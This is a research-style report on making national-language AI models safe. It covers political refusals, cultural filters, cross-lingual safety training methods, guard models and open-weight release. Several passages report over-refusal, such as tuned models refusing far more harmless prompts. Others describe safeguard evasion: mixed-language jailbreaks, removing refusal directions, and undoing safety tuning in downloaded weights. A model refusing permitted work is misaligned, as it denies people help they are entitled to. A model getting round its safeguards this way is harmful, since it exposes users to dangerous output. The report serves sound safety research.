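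A merely cautious model would have treated all three versions alike. The pattern also matches earlier research, which found that Chinese censors target collective action more than criticism. Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity, but the experiment can't show that those rules caused the refusals.

A broader comparison in the same study was inconclusive. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with only eight models, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

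Political limits can also take different forms in different languages. In Chinese, the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment deflected requests more often than they openly refused them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports nearly equal refusal rates for DeepSeek, 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. But the English refusals more often concerned freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while the Chinese ones more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

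A company's online service imposes some of these limits. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited 646 sensitive topics and found that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A national team that downloads the weights avoids that filter, but not restrictions the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues found the China gap among open-weight models too. Teams that build on Qwen or use it as a judge, as the Typhoon-S and Apertus teams did, should therefore test political questions as well as harmful requests.

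High refusal rates in a state's own language don't prove political control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high rates for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT when asked in Russian about political figures. But Google's Bard also refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, compared with 19 percent in English, according to a study cited by Barmettler. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the person.

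State influence can enter earlier, through the text used in pretraining. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles. Such articles make up a substantial share of all web data in several low-resource languages, reaching 17.8 percent in Uyghur. A developer who gathers every available page in one of these languages will also gather a good deal of government messaging.

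*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda and took extra care with Russian text on certain topics, such as LGBT rights. Russian law punishes some views on that subject, so the surviving text misrepresents what Russian speakers think. Choosing what to filter is also a political decision, but the developers have at least explained theirs publicly.

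### Which values should a national model follow?

The best argument for letting a country choose a model's values is that the model will have values either way. If a developer in Qatar doesn't change them, the model keeps the values it learned from mostly Western text and foreign preference data. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) offers an alternative, a filter that gives each answer one score for safety and another for fit with Arab culture. For example, a model might say it is OK to eat frog meat, which is safe advice but ignores the dietary rules of many Arabic speakers. The team based its topics partly on answers that users of Qatar's Fanar chatbot had flagged as culturally inappropriate.

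It is hard to decide whose views should represent the culture. The filter's topics include apostasy, male guardianship, secularism and homosexuality, on which Arabs disagree. Fatehkia and colleagues say they didn't try to capture differences within the Arab world. Under the judges' instructions, only answers that uphold religious, family and social values, or don't touch on them, can get the top cultural score.

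*Fanar 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a person whose parents disapprove of their way of life and who asks a chatbot whether to keep away from them. The chatbot replies that it is fine to set boundaries for the sake of one's mental health. The filter labels this answer safe but culturally misaligned. If an operator blocked it, someone with abusive parents could lose advice they need.

Operators can set separate thresholds for the safety and cultural scores, which should let them block dangerous answers without enforcing custom. But the judges were instructed to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring harmlessness, so the safety score isn't purely a measure of safety. The judges were foreign models, from companies including Alibaba and Google. The filter's cultural scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.79 points on a five-point scale, about the same as the typical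 difference between two human raters. The filter can therefore imitate a typical rater fairly well, but its developers still have to decide whose ratings it should imitate.

Those who fear censorship can argue that the public would rarely see it. Anyone can find and count deleted posts, as Liu and colleagues note, but usually only the person who asked sees a refusal. A government could use a safety rule to deny people help with a peaceful petition, and hardly anyone else would know. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal it either. The safety test in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, accepts two kinds of response on regional political issues, a refusal or an unbiased answer that attacks none of the parties, so a model that refused to discuss any regional conflict would pass.

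The usual reply is that every state restricts some speech and developers must obey the law. That is reasonable when the restriction is narrow, public and open to challenge by citizens in court, but it is a poor defence of unwritten limits on political organising. The Swiss charter has the advantage that any citizen can read it and object, although nobody outside the project had a vote on the first version.

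Others worry more that English-centred safety rules impose foreign values. Their case is strongest when a company treats its own sense of what is offensive, or of how people should treat their parents, as a universal standard. Those who disagree reply that many imported rules aren't especially foreign, because people in Lagos and London both need protection from fraud and poison. Some rules also protect women or minorities against a local majority, and replacing them all with local custom could remove that protection.

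The most defensible approach is probably to keep common rules for serious harm and let each country decide openly how its model handles contested questions. On many of these questions, the model could explain the main positions without choosing one. The Swiss charter tends toward this approach, and a project like PLLuM that collects its own preference data could follow it too, if its annotators don't all share one outlook.

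### Harms that imported rules miss

Some local harms involve no disagreement about values. In the Hausa case from Lemofouet and colleagues' review, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products, which any developer would call harmful. But someone who innocently asks whether a product is safe hasn't made a harmful request, so training a model to refuse such requests doesn't help here. The model needs accurate information about the product's toxicity.

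The same model gave very few unsafe answers in Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, so good results on imported tests don't rule out dangerous local advice. Inuwa-Dutse also found culturally inappropriate answers in Hausa that could amplify hate speech.

A local slur may have no English equivalent, so a list of slurs translated from English won't contain it. Translating the slur into English can turn it into a neutral name for a group, so an English-language judge wouldn't flag it.

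Rumours and stereotypes about communities are harder still, because each word can be harmless by itself. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected 26,139 examples of harmful output from 524 people at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. The study tested image generators, but the gaps it found probably affect language models too. One Nigerian prompt was "A fulani crook in a forest". Someone unfamiliar with Nigeria might see an ordinary picture of a thief, while many Nigerians would recognise a stereotype that links the Fulani, a largely Muslim people, with banditry.

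Not every local objection should become a safety rule. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft, but a model that avoided cats would mostly annoy people. The Fulani stereotype is more dangerous because it could feed hostility towards real people. The Swiss charter's clause against harmful stereotypes would cover it in principle, but the charter doesn't list the stereotypes that matter in Nigeria, and a foreign judge applying it has no such list either.

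## How can a small team make a model safe in its own languages?

A small team's best chance is to start from a foreign model that already refuses harmful requests well in one language, train it on a few hundred to a few thousand checked examples in the team's own language, and add a separate guard model. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this kind of training often cut harmful answers by more than 80 percent. Some of the models also got worse at mathematics or refused more harmless requests. Few tests covered languages with as little data as Igbo or Lao.

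In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues sort the methods by what they change: the training data, the training objective or the model's internal parts. A small team's choice depends first on its resources, because some methods require fluent speakers and others require computing power or people who can analyse a model's internals. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has validated these methods in African languages.

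### Examples in the national language

Machine translation is the easiest source of examples, but PLLuM's team kept only about 5 percent of what it translated. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Paul and colleagues (2025) used a large Llama model to translate preference data into Hindi, leaving code, formulas and web links intact, then discarded the translations that scored poorly on automatic quality measures. Training on the remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

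The Hindi data evidently covered much more than safety, so refusals may not have improved as much as other behaviour. Even so, a team with little money should probably spend it on checking examples before collecting more.

Harmful prompts are also hard to translate because a well-behaved model often refuses to process them. Neuwinger and colleagues get around this by taking out the harmful words first:

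1. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps. In an invented example, "How can I get heroin into a prison?" becomes "How can I get SUBSTANCE into BUILDING?"
2. The model translates this harmless template, and a second model checks the translation.
3. The first model fills the gaps in the new language. It can use general harmful terms, the names of real local groups and institutions, or innocent terms such as a birthday cake and a hospital ward.
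4. The second model rejects versions that have lost their meaning, and supposedly harmless ones that are still harmful.

This turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, or roughly 40,000 per language. The researchers used the data to fine-tune four small chat models on both refusals and helpful answers, then applied direct preference optimization to answers that the tuned models had written. These are the results on translated HarmBench prompts and a school mathematics test:

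| Chat model | Unsafe answers, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. But all four models lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, which the researchers blame on aggressive training settings and perhaps on the general examples they mixed in. Olmo became much safer partly by refusing seven times as many harmless prompts.

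The test prompts came from the same template process as the training data, although from different English originals, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts. Apertus 8B and Llama got slightly worse on a separate test of toxic text. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent, while Apertus 8B's fell from 82.6 to 34.6 percent. The researchers' automatic judge rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so a good model would refuse some of them.

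### Translated, localised or native?

Neuwinger and colleagues filled the gaps in otherwise identical prompts with either general or local terms. The translated prompts, which used general terms, drew unsafe answers about as often as the localised ones. But fewer than half of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one version did so in both. A team that tests only translated prompts would therefore miss some failures that involve local terms.

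The main training results don't separate the localised examples from the other kind of data, so they don't show how much the localised examples added. Each localised prompt also keeps the label of its English original. A request about a political movement could become far more serious when the name of a local terrorist group is filled in, but its label would stay the same.

Instead of translating prompts, a team can generate them directly in each language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) did this for 12 European languages by giving a Mistral model a type of crime, a specific activity and a style of attack. This produced over 100,000 prompts per language, and strict filtering left about 4,000 pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.

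They used the data to test whether training in English alone is enough. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then applied direct preference optimization with different mixtures of languages. The table shows attack success rates. The six lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

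| Training data | Pairs | 8B, six high-resource languages | 8B, six lower-resource languages | 70B, six high-resource languages | 70B, six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's own chat model | unknown | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

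Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is insufficient, but their results support this for the large model and not the small one. Attacks on the large model in Slovenian succeeded 19.8 percent of the time after English-only training and 1.5 percent after training in all 12 languages. The small model did better with English alone, even though the multilingual set had 12 times as many pairs. A team with a small model and little data may therefore be able to train in English alone, though this may not hold for a language further from English than Slovenian.

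Training only in the weakest language looks like a poor choice. When the researchers trained the small model on one language at a time, English gave the lowest attack success rates overall, while Latvian and Lithuanian gave the highest. So a Latvian team should probably keep some English examples in the mixture. It would also need to add harmless prompts with helpful answers, because the preferred answer to every prompt in this dataset is a refusal.

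### How reward-gap optimisation carries refusals across languages

In ordinary preference tuning, the model learns from every translated pair, including badly translated ones. To avoid this, *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own behaviour in its strongest language as the target. Despite its full name, multilingual reward gap optimisation, the method doesn't need a reward model.

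The "reward gap" is how much more probable the model finds a safe answer than an unsafe one. Zhao and colleagues calculate it from the logarithm of each answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in tokens:

gap = (log probability of safe answer ÷ its length) − (log probability of unsafe answer ÷ its length)

Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English, where 9 percent of attacks succeeded. In Swahili the gap was only 0.05, and 57 percent succeeded. Training works as follows:

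1. An untouched copy of the model calculates the gap for an English question with one safe and one unsafe answer.
2. The model in training calculates the gap for the same question and answers in Swahili.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the Swahili gap closer to the English one.
4. A second term keeps the model's internal state on the English question close to that of the untouched copy, to protect its existing abilities.

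The objective that training tries to make as small as possible, averaged over all examples, is:

loss = (β × gap_weak − gap_strong)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

Here β is a scaling factor, h is the model's internal state at the end of the English question, and h₀ is the untouched copy's state at the same point. In an invented example with β = 1, an English gap of 1.6 and a Swahili gap of 0.1 give a first term of (0.1 − 1.6)² = 2.25. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.1, the term falls to 0.25. The target differs for each question, so the model doesn't have to prefer every refusal equally strongly.

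Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages, 700 pairs in all. Their method cut Llama's average attack success rate on Deng and colleagues' multilingual prompts from 31.9 to 6.0 percent. Direct preference optimization on the same pairs lowered the rate to nearly 15 percent and barely helped in Swahili.

General ability held up well. Across the six other languages, Llama's knowledge score fell from 45.4 to 44.7 percent and its mathematics score rose from 40.1 to 44.7. However, the main results don't include over-refusal, and a model that learns to prefer refusing harmful questions may also refuse more harmless ones.

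Small changes to the method can leave the model less safe than it was before training. The attack success rate rose to 45 percent without the division by length, and to 58 percent with Bengali as the target language. The method can only transfer refusals that the model already makes, so it would do little for a team starting from a base model.

### Other ways to train with little data

Bu and colleagues (2026) go further and do without answers in the weaker languages. In Lemofouet and colleagues' account, their multilingual consistency loss compares the model's internal representations of the same content in different languages:

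1. The model processes a prompt and its translations, which gives one list of numbers per language.
2. The loss is higher when these lists point in different directions.
3. A single training update reduces this loss along with the ordinary safety loss in the strong language.

The model's internal state on a harmful Swahili request thus moves towards its state on the same request in English, which it already refuses. A team would need translated prompts but no translated refusals. According to the review, this method generalises better across languages and tasks.

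Both methods copy the English model's failures to detect harm along with its refusals. If the model doesn't flag a Nigerian stereotype as harmful in English, matching the Hausa behaviour to the English won't help. The team would still need its own examples of local harms.

A team may also find it hard to collect pairs of answers, but Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only single answers marked good or bad. Lim and colleagues (2025) used it after supervised fine-tuning and reduced toxicity by 99 percent in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English. Their test measured toxic text and did not cover refusals.

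Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. Max Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and in some cases jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points. The cause was answers that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped. Filtering these out reduced the damage, so a team that uses a teacher model should read its refusals before training on them.

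### Editing the model's internals

Some methods need very little training, or none, but they require full access to the weights and someone who can analyse them. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two that involve no further training:

- **Sparse weight editing.** Liang and colleagues (2026) find the small set of weights that matter most for refusing in a strong language. They then calculate, in one step, a change that makes harmful requests in weaker languages produce internal states like those that lead to refusals. Attack success rates fell in low-resource languages on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with negligible effect on reasoning.
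- **Layer transplanting.** Shin and Hwang (2026) compare the activity in each layer to find those that carry the most safety-related information in a safety-tuned model. They copy these layers into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Safety improved on Deng and colleagues' prompts, and the model kept its scores for knowledge, reading and mathematics.

Transplanting might suit many sovereign projects. It requires two models with layers of the same shape, so a team that has adapted Meta's base model to Thai, for example, could take layers from Meta's chat version. The team would then have to check the model's Thai carefully, since the copied layers contain none of the adaptation.

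Miao and colleagues do train the model, but update less than 1 percent of its weights. They train only the English safety pathways, the chains of neurons involved in refusing, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Deng and colleagues' prompts:

| Method | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
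| Original chat model | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6.3% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Pathway training | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

Pathway training has the best average, but its lead over MPO is small, and the two methods don't seem to have used the same training examples. In Bengali, they differ by about five answers out of 315. Even with the best method, the model gave harmful answers much more often in Bengali than in English.

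A team also may not need to find the pathways. Across a larger set of languages, training the chosen pathways cut Llama's average attack success rate from 31.9 percent to 5.0 percent, while training randomly chosen ones cut it to 9.0 percent. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights, cut it to 5.9 percent. On Google's Gemma 2, LoRA and pathway training both resulted in a rate of 2.5 percent.

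Only Alibaba's Qwen3 8B showed a large advantage for the chosen pathways, at 8.3 percent against about 25 percent for the alternatives. The Qwen results need more caution, though, because the model's starting rate is 28.1 percent in that comparison and 15.2 percent in another. Pathway training did preserve general ability better than LoRA, and it left Llama's scores in mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged.

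On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, refusals fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent for Llama and from 0.8 to 0.4 for Gemma, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 for Qwen3. A team shouldn't assume that a method with no side effects on one model will have none on another.

Pathway training also worked in languages missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one language at a time, the success rate of attacks on Gemma in that language fell from 13.7 to 2.9 percent for Nepali and from 13.0 to 7.3 percent for Bengali.

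### Guard models and their false alarms

A team that can't or doesn't want to retrain its model can screen the model's answers with a guard model. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guards with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters for seven Southeast Asian languages and English. Language models wrote prompts and answers about local food, festivals, politics and other subjects, in the voices of people of different ages. Another model judged each example ten times, and the average judgment determined whether the example was labeled safe, sensitive or harmful.

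This produced 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked samples and found that 8 percent were low quality, mostly in Burmese. Few small teams could train on that much data, but 200,000 examples were enough for a competitive average score. The larger set mainly improved coverage of rare cases.

Tasawong and colleagues compared the guards on SEA-SafeguardBench, which several of the same researchers had built. The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The table shows scores on the general part of the test, averaged over the eight languages except in the last column.

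| Guard, screening answers | F1 | False alarms | Harmless answers flagged per 1,000 | F1 in Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-4B | 79.5 | 24.4% | 244 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 80.1 | 24.5% | 245 | 79.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 72.7 | 7.2% | 72 | 56.6 |
| LionGuard 2 (Singapore) | 60.5 | 34.4% | 344 | 29.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 41.9 | 9.7% | 97 | 29.2 |

SEA-Guard-4B catches far more harm than Google's service, but it would also block 244 of every 1,000 harmless answers, 147 more than Google's. If a public chatbot gave 10 harmful answers for every 1,000 harmless ones and SEA-Guard caught all 10, only 10 of its 254 warnings, or 4 percent, would be correct. Ordinary answers about recipes or bus times should cause fewer false alarms than the answers in a safety test, but an operator needs to measure this before blocking anything automatically.

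Much of the difference between SEA-Guard-4B and Llama Guard seems to come from how readily they flag content as harmful. They scored 87.5 and 87.4 on a measure that doesn't depend on the flagging threshold. A team might therefore get a better balance between missed harms and false alarms by adjusting an existing guard's threshold than by training a new guard.

The regional training made more difference on cultural subjects. SEA-Guard-4B had an F1 score of 49.4, with 7.4 percent false alarms, at detecting answers in Southeast Asian languages that could encourage locally harmful behaviour. Qwen3Guard scored 31.4, Llama Guard 21.8 and Google's service 2.6. SEA-Guard was much less useful for screening prompts on these subjects, because it flagged 49 percent of the harmless ones in regional languages and 57 percent in English. Some of these may have been sensitive prompts, which count as safe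 in the test. A team using SEA-Guard should probably screen answers and let most prompts through.

LionGuard 2 did poorly partly because its developers built it for Singapore, where few people write in Burmese or Thai. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it beat commercial services across 17 other tests. Its developers also found that adding carelessly translated training data made it worse.

CultureGuard (2025) also supports using local data. Its developers had language models generate culturally adapted examples, filtered them with a classifier and asked native speakers to validate them. The guard they trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, did better outside English than guards trained on translated English data. It also worked in languages that weren't in its training data.

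### A small Polish classifier

A guard doesn't have to be large. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, had people review and correct Llama Guard's labels on over 7,000 Polish prompts and answers. They used 6,487 of these to train HerBERT, a small Polish language model that classifies text instead of generating it. They then tested it on 900 other items and on copies with typing errors, missing accents and swapped letters. The scores below average the F1 for safe and unsafe text:

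| Classifier | Training data added | Clean text | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | Polish set only | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| HerBERT | Polish set and about 143,500 mostly translated items | 93.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Polish set only | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Polish set and about 143,500 mostly translated items | 93.8 | 81.4 |

The small classifier was about as accurate as the much larger guard on clean text and considerably better on misspelled text. The extra data barely helped HerBERT on clean text and made it less reliable on misspelled text. A few thousand hand-checked examples may therefore be enough for a useful guard, at least in a language that already has a good small model like HerBERT.

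The test set came from the same collection as the training data, which probably helped every model trained on that data. It also contains 700 unsafe items and only 200 safe ones, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms a public service would have.

Where no such model exists, a team can translate text into English and use an English classifier. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which this beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn that translation can add or hide toxic content, especially in dialects and text that mixes languages. Classifiers can also flag dialect or reclaimed slurs as abuse, so they may block some speakers' ordinary language.

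### A practical order of work

Most of the training results come from small models. Zhao, Miao, Neuwinger and their colleagues trained only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment in 12 European languages included a 70-billion-parameter model, and the best mixture of languages differed between the two model sizes, so the other findings may not hold for larger models either. The tests of MPO and pathway training used translated English prompts, so they provide little evidence about local harms. SEA-Guard has better evidence on local subjects, but its developers helped write the test.

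With those limits in mind, a team of a few people could work in this order:

1. **Choose the starting model by testing it.** Send several chat models the same harmful and harmless prompts in English and the national language. Good refusals in at least one language give the later methods something to transfer, and choosing a better model costs far less than repairing a bad one.
2. **Write a small local set.** A few fluent speakers could write several hundred harmful prompts about local frauds, slurs and rumours, with a harmless counterpart for each. They should set aside a third for testing before any training starts. They should also list questions that need an accurate answer instead of a refusal, such as whether a local product is poisonous.
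3. **Add checked translations.** Templates can supply more variety than a few people could write. The team should discard doubtful translations and keep some English examples.
4. **Train lightly.** LoRA with direct preference optimization is a sensible first attempt because the tools are standard. If the language still lags far behind English, MPO is the next thing to try. Each version needs a test of over-refusal and mathematics as well as safety.
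5. **Put a guard on the answers.** The team should compare existing guards on its own examples before training one, and set the threshold using harmless answers from realistic conversations. A person can review the flagged answers at first, before the guard blocks anything automatically.
6. **Attack the whole system.** Testers should include misspellings, long conversations and prompts that mix languages, which many people use in everyday speech. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's refusals up to 40 percent of the time.

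A small team can leave weight editing and layer transplanting for later unless someone on it already knows how to do them. If the team has time for only one of the training steps, it should train on local examples, because foreign companies are unlikely to write those.

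## How are sovereign models released, and what does open release change?

Most of the sovereign models compared below are open-weight or fully open, so anyone can download, change and run them without asking the developer. Outsiders can therefore check and improve a model's safety in their own language. But the developer can't correct copies already downloaded, and much of the safety work passes to whoever runs the model. Few of those operators have published what they do about safety.

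### What comes with each model

| Model | What the developers published | Safety results by language | Terms, guard model or reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, Switzerland | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Recognising harm in 12 languages; refusals in English | Apache 2.0 licence; public page for reporting bad answers |
| Apertus 1.5, Switzerland | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | 60 languages, in a paper by project members | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy; contact email |
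| PLLuM, Poland | Weights of 18 models, some data | Polish | Guard, a Polish guard model |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Singapore | Weights of four models | Recognising harm in seven languages | SEA-Guard, a separate project |
| Typhoon-S, Thailand | Weights and training recipe | None | Research preview |
| Jupiter-N, UK | Weights and post-training data | English only | Open licences |
| K-EXAONE, South Korea | Weights | Korean and English, from outside testers | LG's own licence |
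| ALLaM 7B, Saudi Arabia | Weights of a preview version | English, from the Apertus team | Preview release |
| Llama 3, US (for reference) | Weights | Red-teaming in eight languages | Meta's own licence; Llama Guard |

AI Singapore's breakdown is the most useful for someone choosing a model. *SEA-LION-v4.8 Collection* (2026) lists a safety score for each of seven languages, some of them very low. The smaller model scored 0 in both Burmese and Tamil, which is no better than guessing. An operator in Myanmar can therefore see that the model needs extra protection.

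Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag ran the 60-language test of Apertus 1.5. All three are listed as project members in *Apertus 1.5*, so this was not an outside test.

A model can be very open and still come with little safety information. The European Open Source AI Index checks releases against 14 items, such as training data, weights, code and licences. In September 2025 it found all of them available for Apertus except a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and some means of access. None of the 14 items covers safety results, a guard model or a way to report harmful answers.

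Apertus 1.0 has a reporting channel, a public repository where users can post bad answers. It will mostly attract people who are already familiar with code repositories. Someone who gets dangerous advice in Hausa from an app may not know that the app runs on Apertus. Qatar's Fanar chatbot makes reporting easier, because its users can flag an answer where they see it.

To download Apertus 1.5, people must accept a usage policy and share their email address and username with the project, according to the smaller model's information page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Another developer's text-only version, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, keeps the policy but automatically grants access to anyone who accepts it.

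Acceptable use policies are hard to enforce. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A team that releases its weights openly has even fewer means of enforcement, because it never sees users' prompts.

### Why the Apertus team left jailbreaks to operators

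Anyone who can download a model's weights can train them further and undo the safety tuning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore argue that refusals alone can't stop people from extracting dangerous knowledge the model learned in pretraining. They began their precautions with the pretraining data, removing toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out.

Refusals often fail outside English, so the team ran the multilingual safety tests that were available, but it acknowledges that these do not cover all the languages in its training data. A model that writes well in small languages could also help someone produce propaganda in them, so the team tested for that by hand.

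Their third consideration is that too much emphasis on safety makes a model less helpful. Developers can't suppress every potentially harmful behaviour without impairing some legitimate uses. The team didn't pursue jailbreak resistance because anyone could remove it, and instead relied on operators to add guardrails in production.

The starting point is sound, but the data filters only partly address it. They target abusive, private and unauthorised text, not technical material such as a chemistry textbook, so on their own they give little reason to think that Apertus lacks dangerous technical knowledge. The team's manual tests are better evidence on that.

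The decision about jailbreaks also doesn't account for how much easier they are than retraining. Retraining a model takes some skill and hardware, while anyone can paste in a disguised prompt they found online. People who use Apertus through a website can't retrain it, so resistance to jailbreaks would still stop some of them from misusing it, although other users might lose some helpful answers.

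In the team's favour, an operator can add a guard model and update it whenever a new jailbreak appears, if the guard works in the user's language. But PLLuM's Guard covers only Polish and SEA-Guard covers eight languages, while the post-training data for Apertus covers 149. Speakers of a language with no usable guard don't get the protection that the team left to guard models.

The plan also fails when people run the model themselves. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 needs about 12 gigabytes of video memory, according to LM Studio's *Apertus 2509*, so a good home computer can run it. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, recommends that people download version 1.5 if they want to work offline and send nothing to a third party.

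A guard would do little to stop a malicious person running a model at home, who could switch it off. It matters more for someone in distress who asks a model on their own computer about self-harm. That person probably asks directly, so resistance to jailbreaks would hardly help them, and they need a model that responds well to direct requests in their language. Apertus 1.0 handled direct requests fairly well in English, but nobody has published comparable results for most of its other languages.

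### The tests before release

The team tested Apertus 1.0 by hand for five risks before releasing it. For each risk, the team also named an ability it wanted the model to keep, such as writing fiction that involves weapons or answering general questions about medicine.

| Risk | What the team found | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in low-resource languages | Software, and sometimes readers, could tell the text from human writing | Sufficiently mitigated |
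| Chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Nothing more useful than other quickly available sources | Sufficiently mitigated |
| Military tactics | No sufficiently detailed or useful advice | Sufficiently mitigated |
| Medical misinformation | Usually resisted, but less reliably in lower-resource languages | No reason to block release |
| Claims about private people | Consistent refusals, except for some names close to those of public figures | Sufficiently mitigated |

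The team found room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release. The weapons test was well designed for an open model. The testers used a jailbroken version, so refusals couldn't hide the model's knowledge, and they checked whether it could identify procedures that experts consider dangerous. The model gave only general warnings about these procedures in every language tested.

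The conclusion about disinformation is less convincing. Common detection tools consistently flagged the model's text and did not flag human writing, and in the least-resourced languages and dialects the text had oddities that readers could notice. But few people run a detector on a message from a relative, and the oddities will become rarer as the model improves in those languages, which is the project's goal. The team doesn't name the languages it tested or report how many people took part, and it tested whether readers could spot the text, not whether the text would persuade them.

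Apertus passed on medical misinformation partly because it did much better than other open-weight models. That is a good reason to choose it over those models, but speakers of a small language could still get dangerous advice from it. The Apertus team acknowledges that this risk needs more systematic testing.

For version 1.5, the list grew to nine risks and now includes sexual abuse, offensive cybersecurity and instructions hidden in images or sound. According to *Apertus 1.5*, each release candidate had to pass a manual evaluation, and independent third parties got early access. This process is stronger because outsiders may notice problems that the developers have grown used to.

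### What outsiders can do with an open model

Much of the research on why refusals fail outside English depended on open weights, because outsiders cannot measure refusal directions or disable safety pathways in a closed model. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a company may alter or withdraw an online service.

Fully open models also let researchers compare stages of training. The Swiss team published versions of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 saved after continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference tuning, along with the final version. A researcher could send the same harmful Hausa prompts to all five versions and find the stage at which refusals got stronger or weaker. But someone who wants a model with fewer refusals may only need to pick an earlier version.

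The published training steps also show that only the smaller of the two Apertus 1.5 models went through the final stage, which aligns the model with the project's charter. Without this information, users of the 70-billion-parameter model might assume that it had the same training.

Drayson published all of Jupiter-N's post-training data, so anyone who reads Welsh could count the refusals among its 20,000 Welsh conversations. If they found very few, Welsh speakers could write more and train a better version without waiting for Drayson. This is probably the best argument for open release in small languages, because their speakers may be the only people both able and willing to do the work.

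People do adapt open models, though not necessarily to make them safer. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than a hundred derivatives of Apertus. One comes from AI Singapore, which chose Apertus partly because researchers could know exactly what data went into it. Adaptation can weaken a model's refusals, but it is unknown how many of these projects tested refusals before and after adapting the model.

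Outside audits can also hold a project to its own standards. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the training data summaries that developers publish. It gave the Apertus 1.0 summary an A, with 92.9 percent, its highest grade up to then. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the newer summary 54.2 percent and a C for transparency. The lab graded it in August, two months before the full technical report came out. The grade covers only the summary, not the data or the model's safety. Closed developers can publish such summaries too, but outsiders can check an open project's summary against the data.

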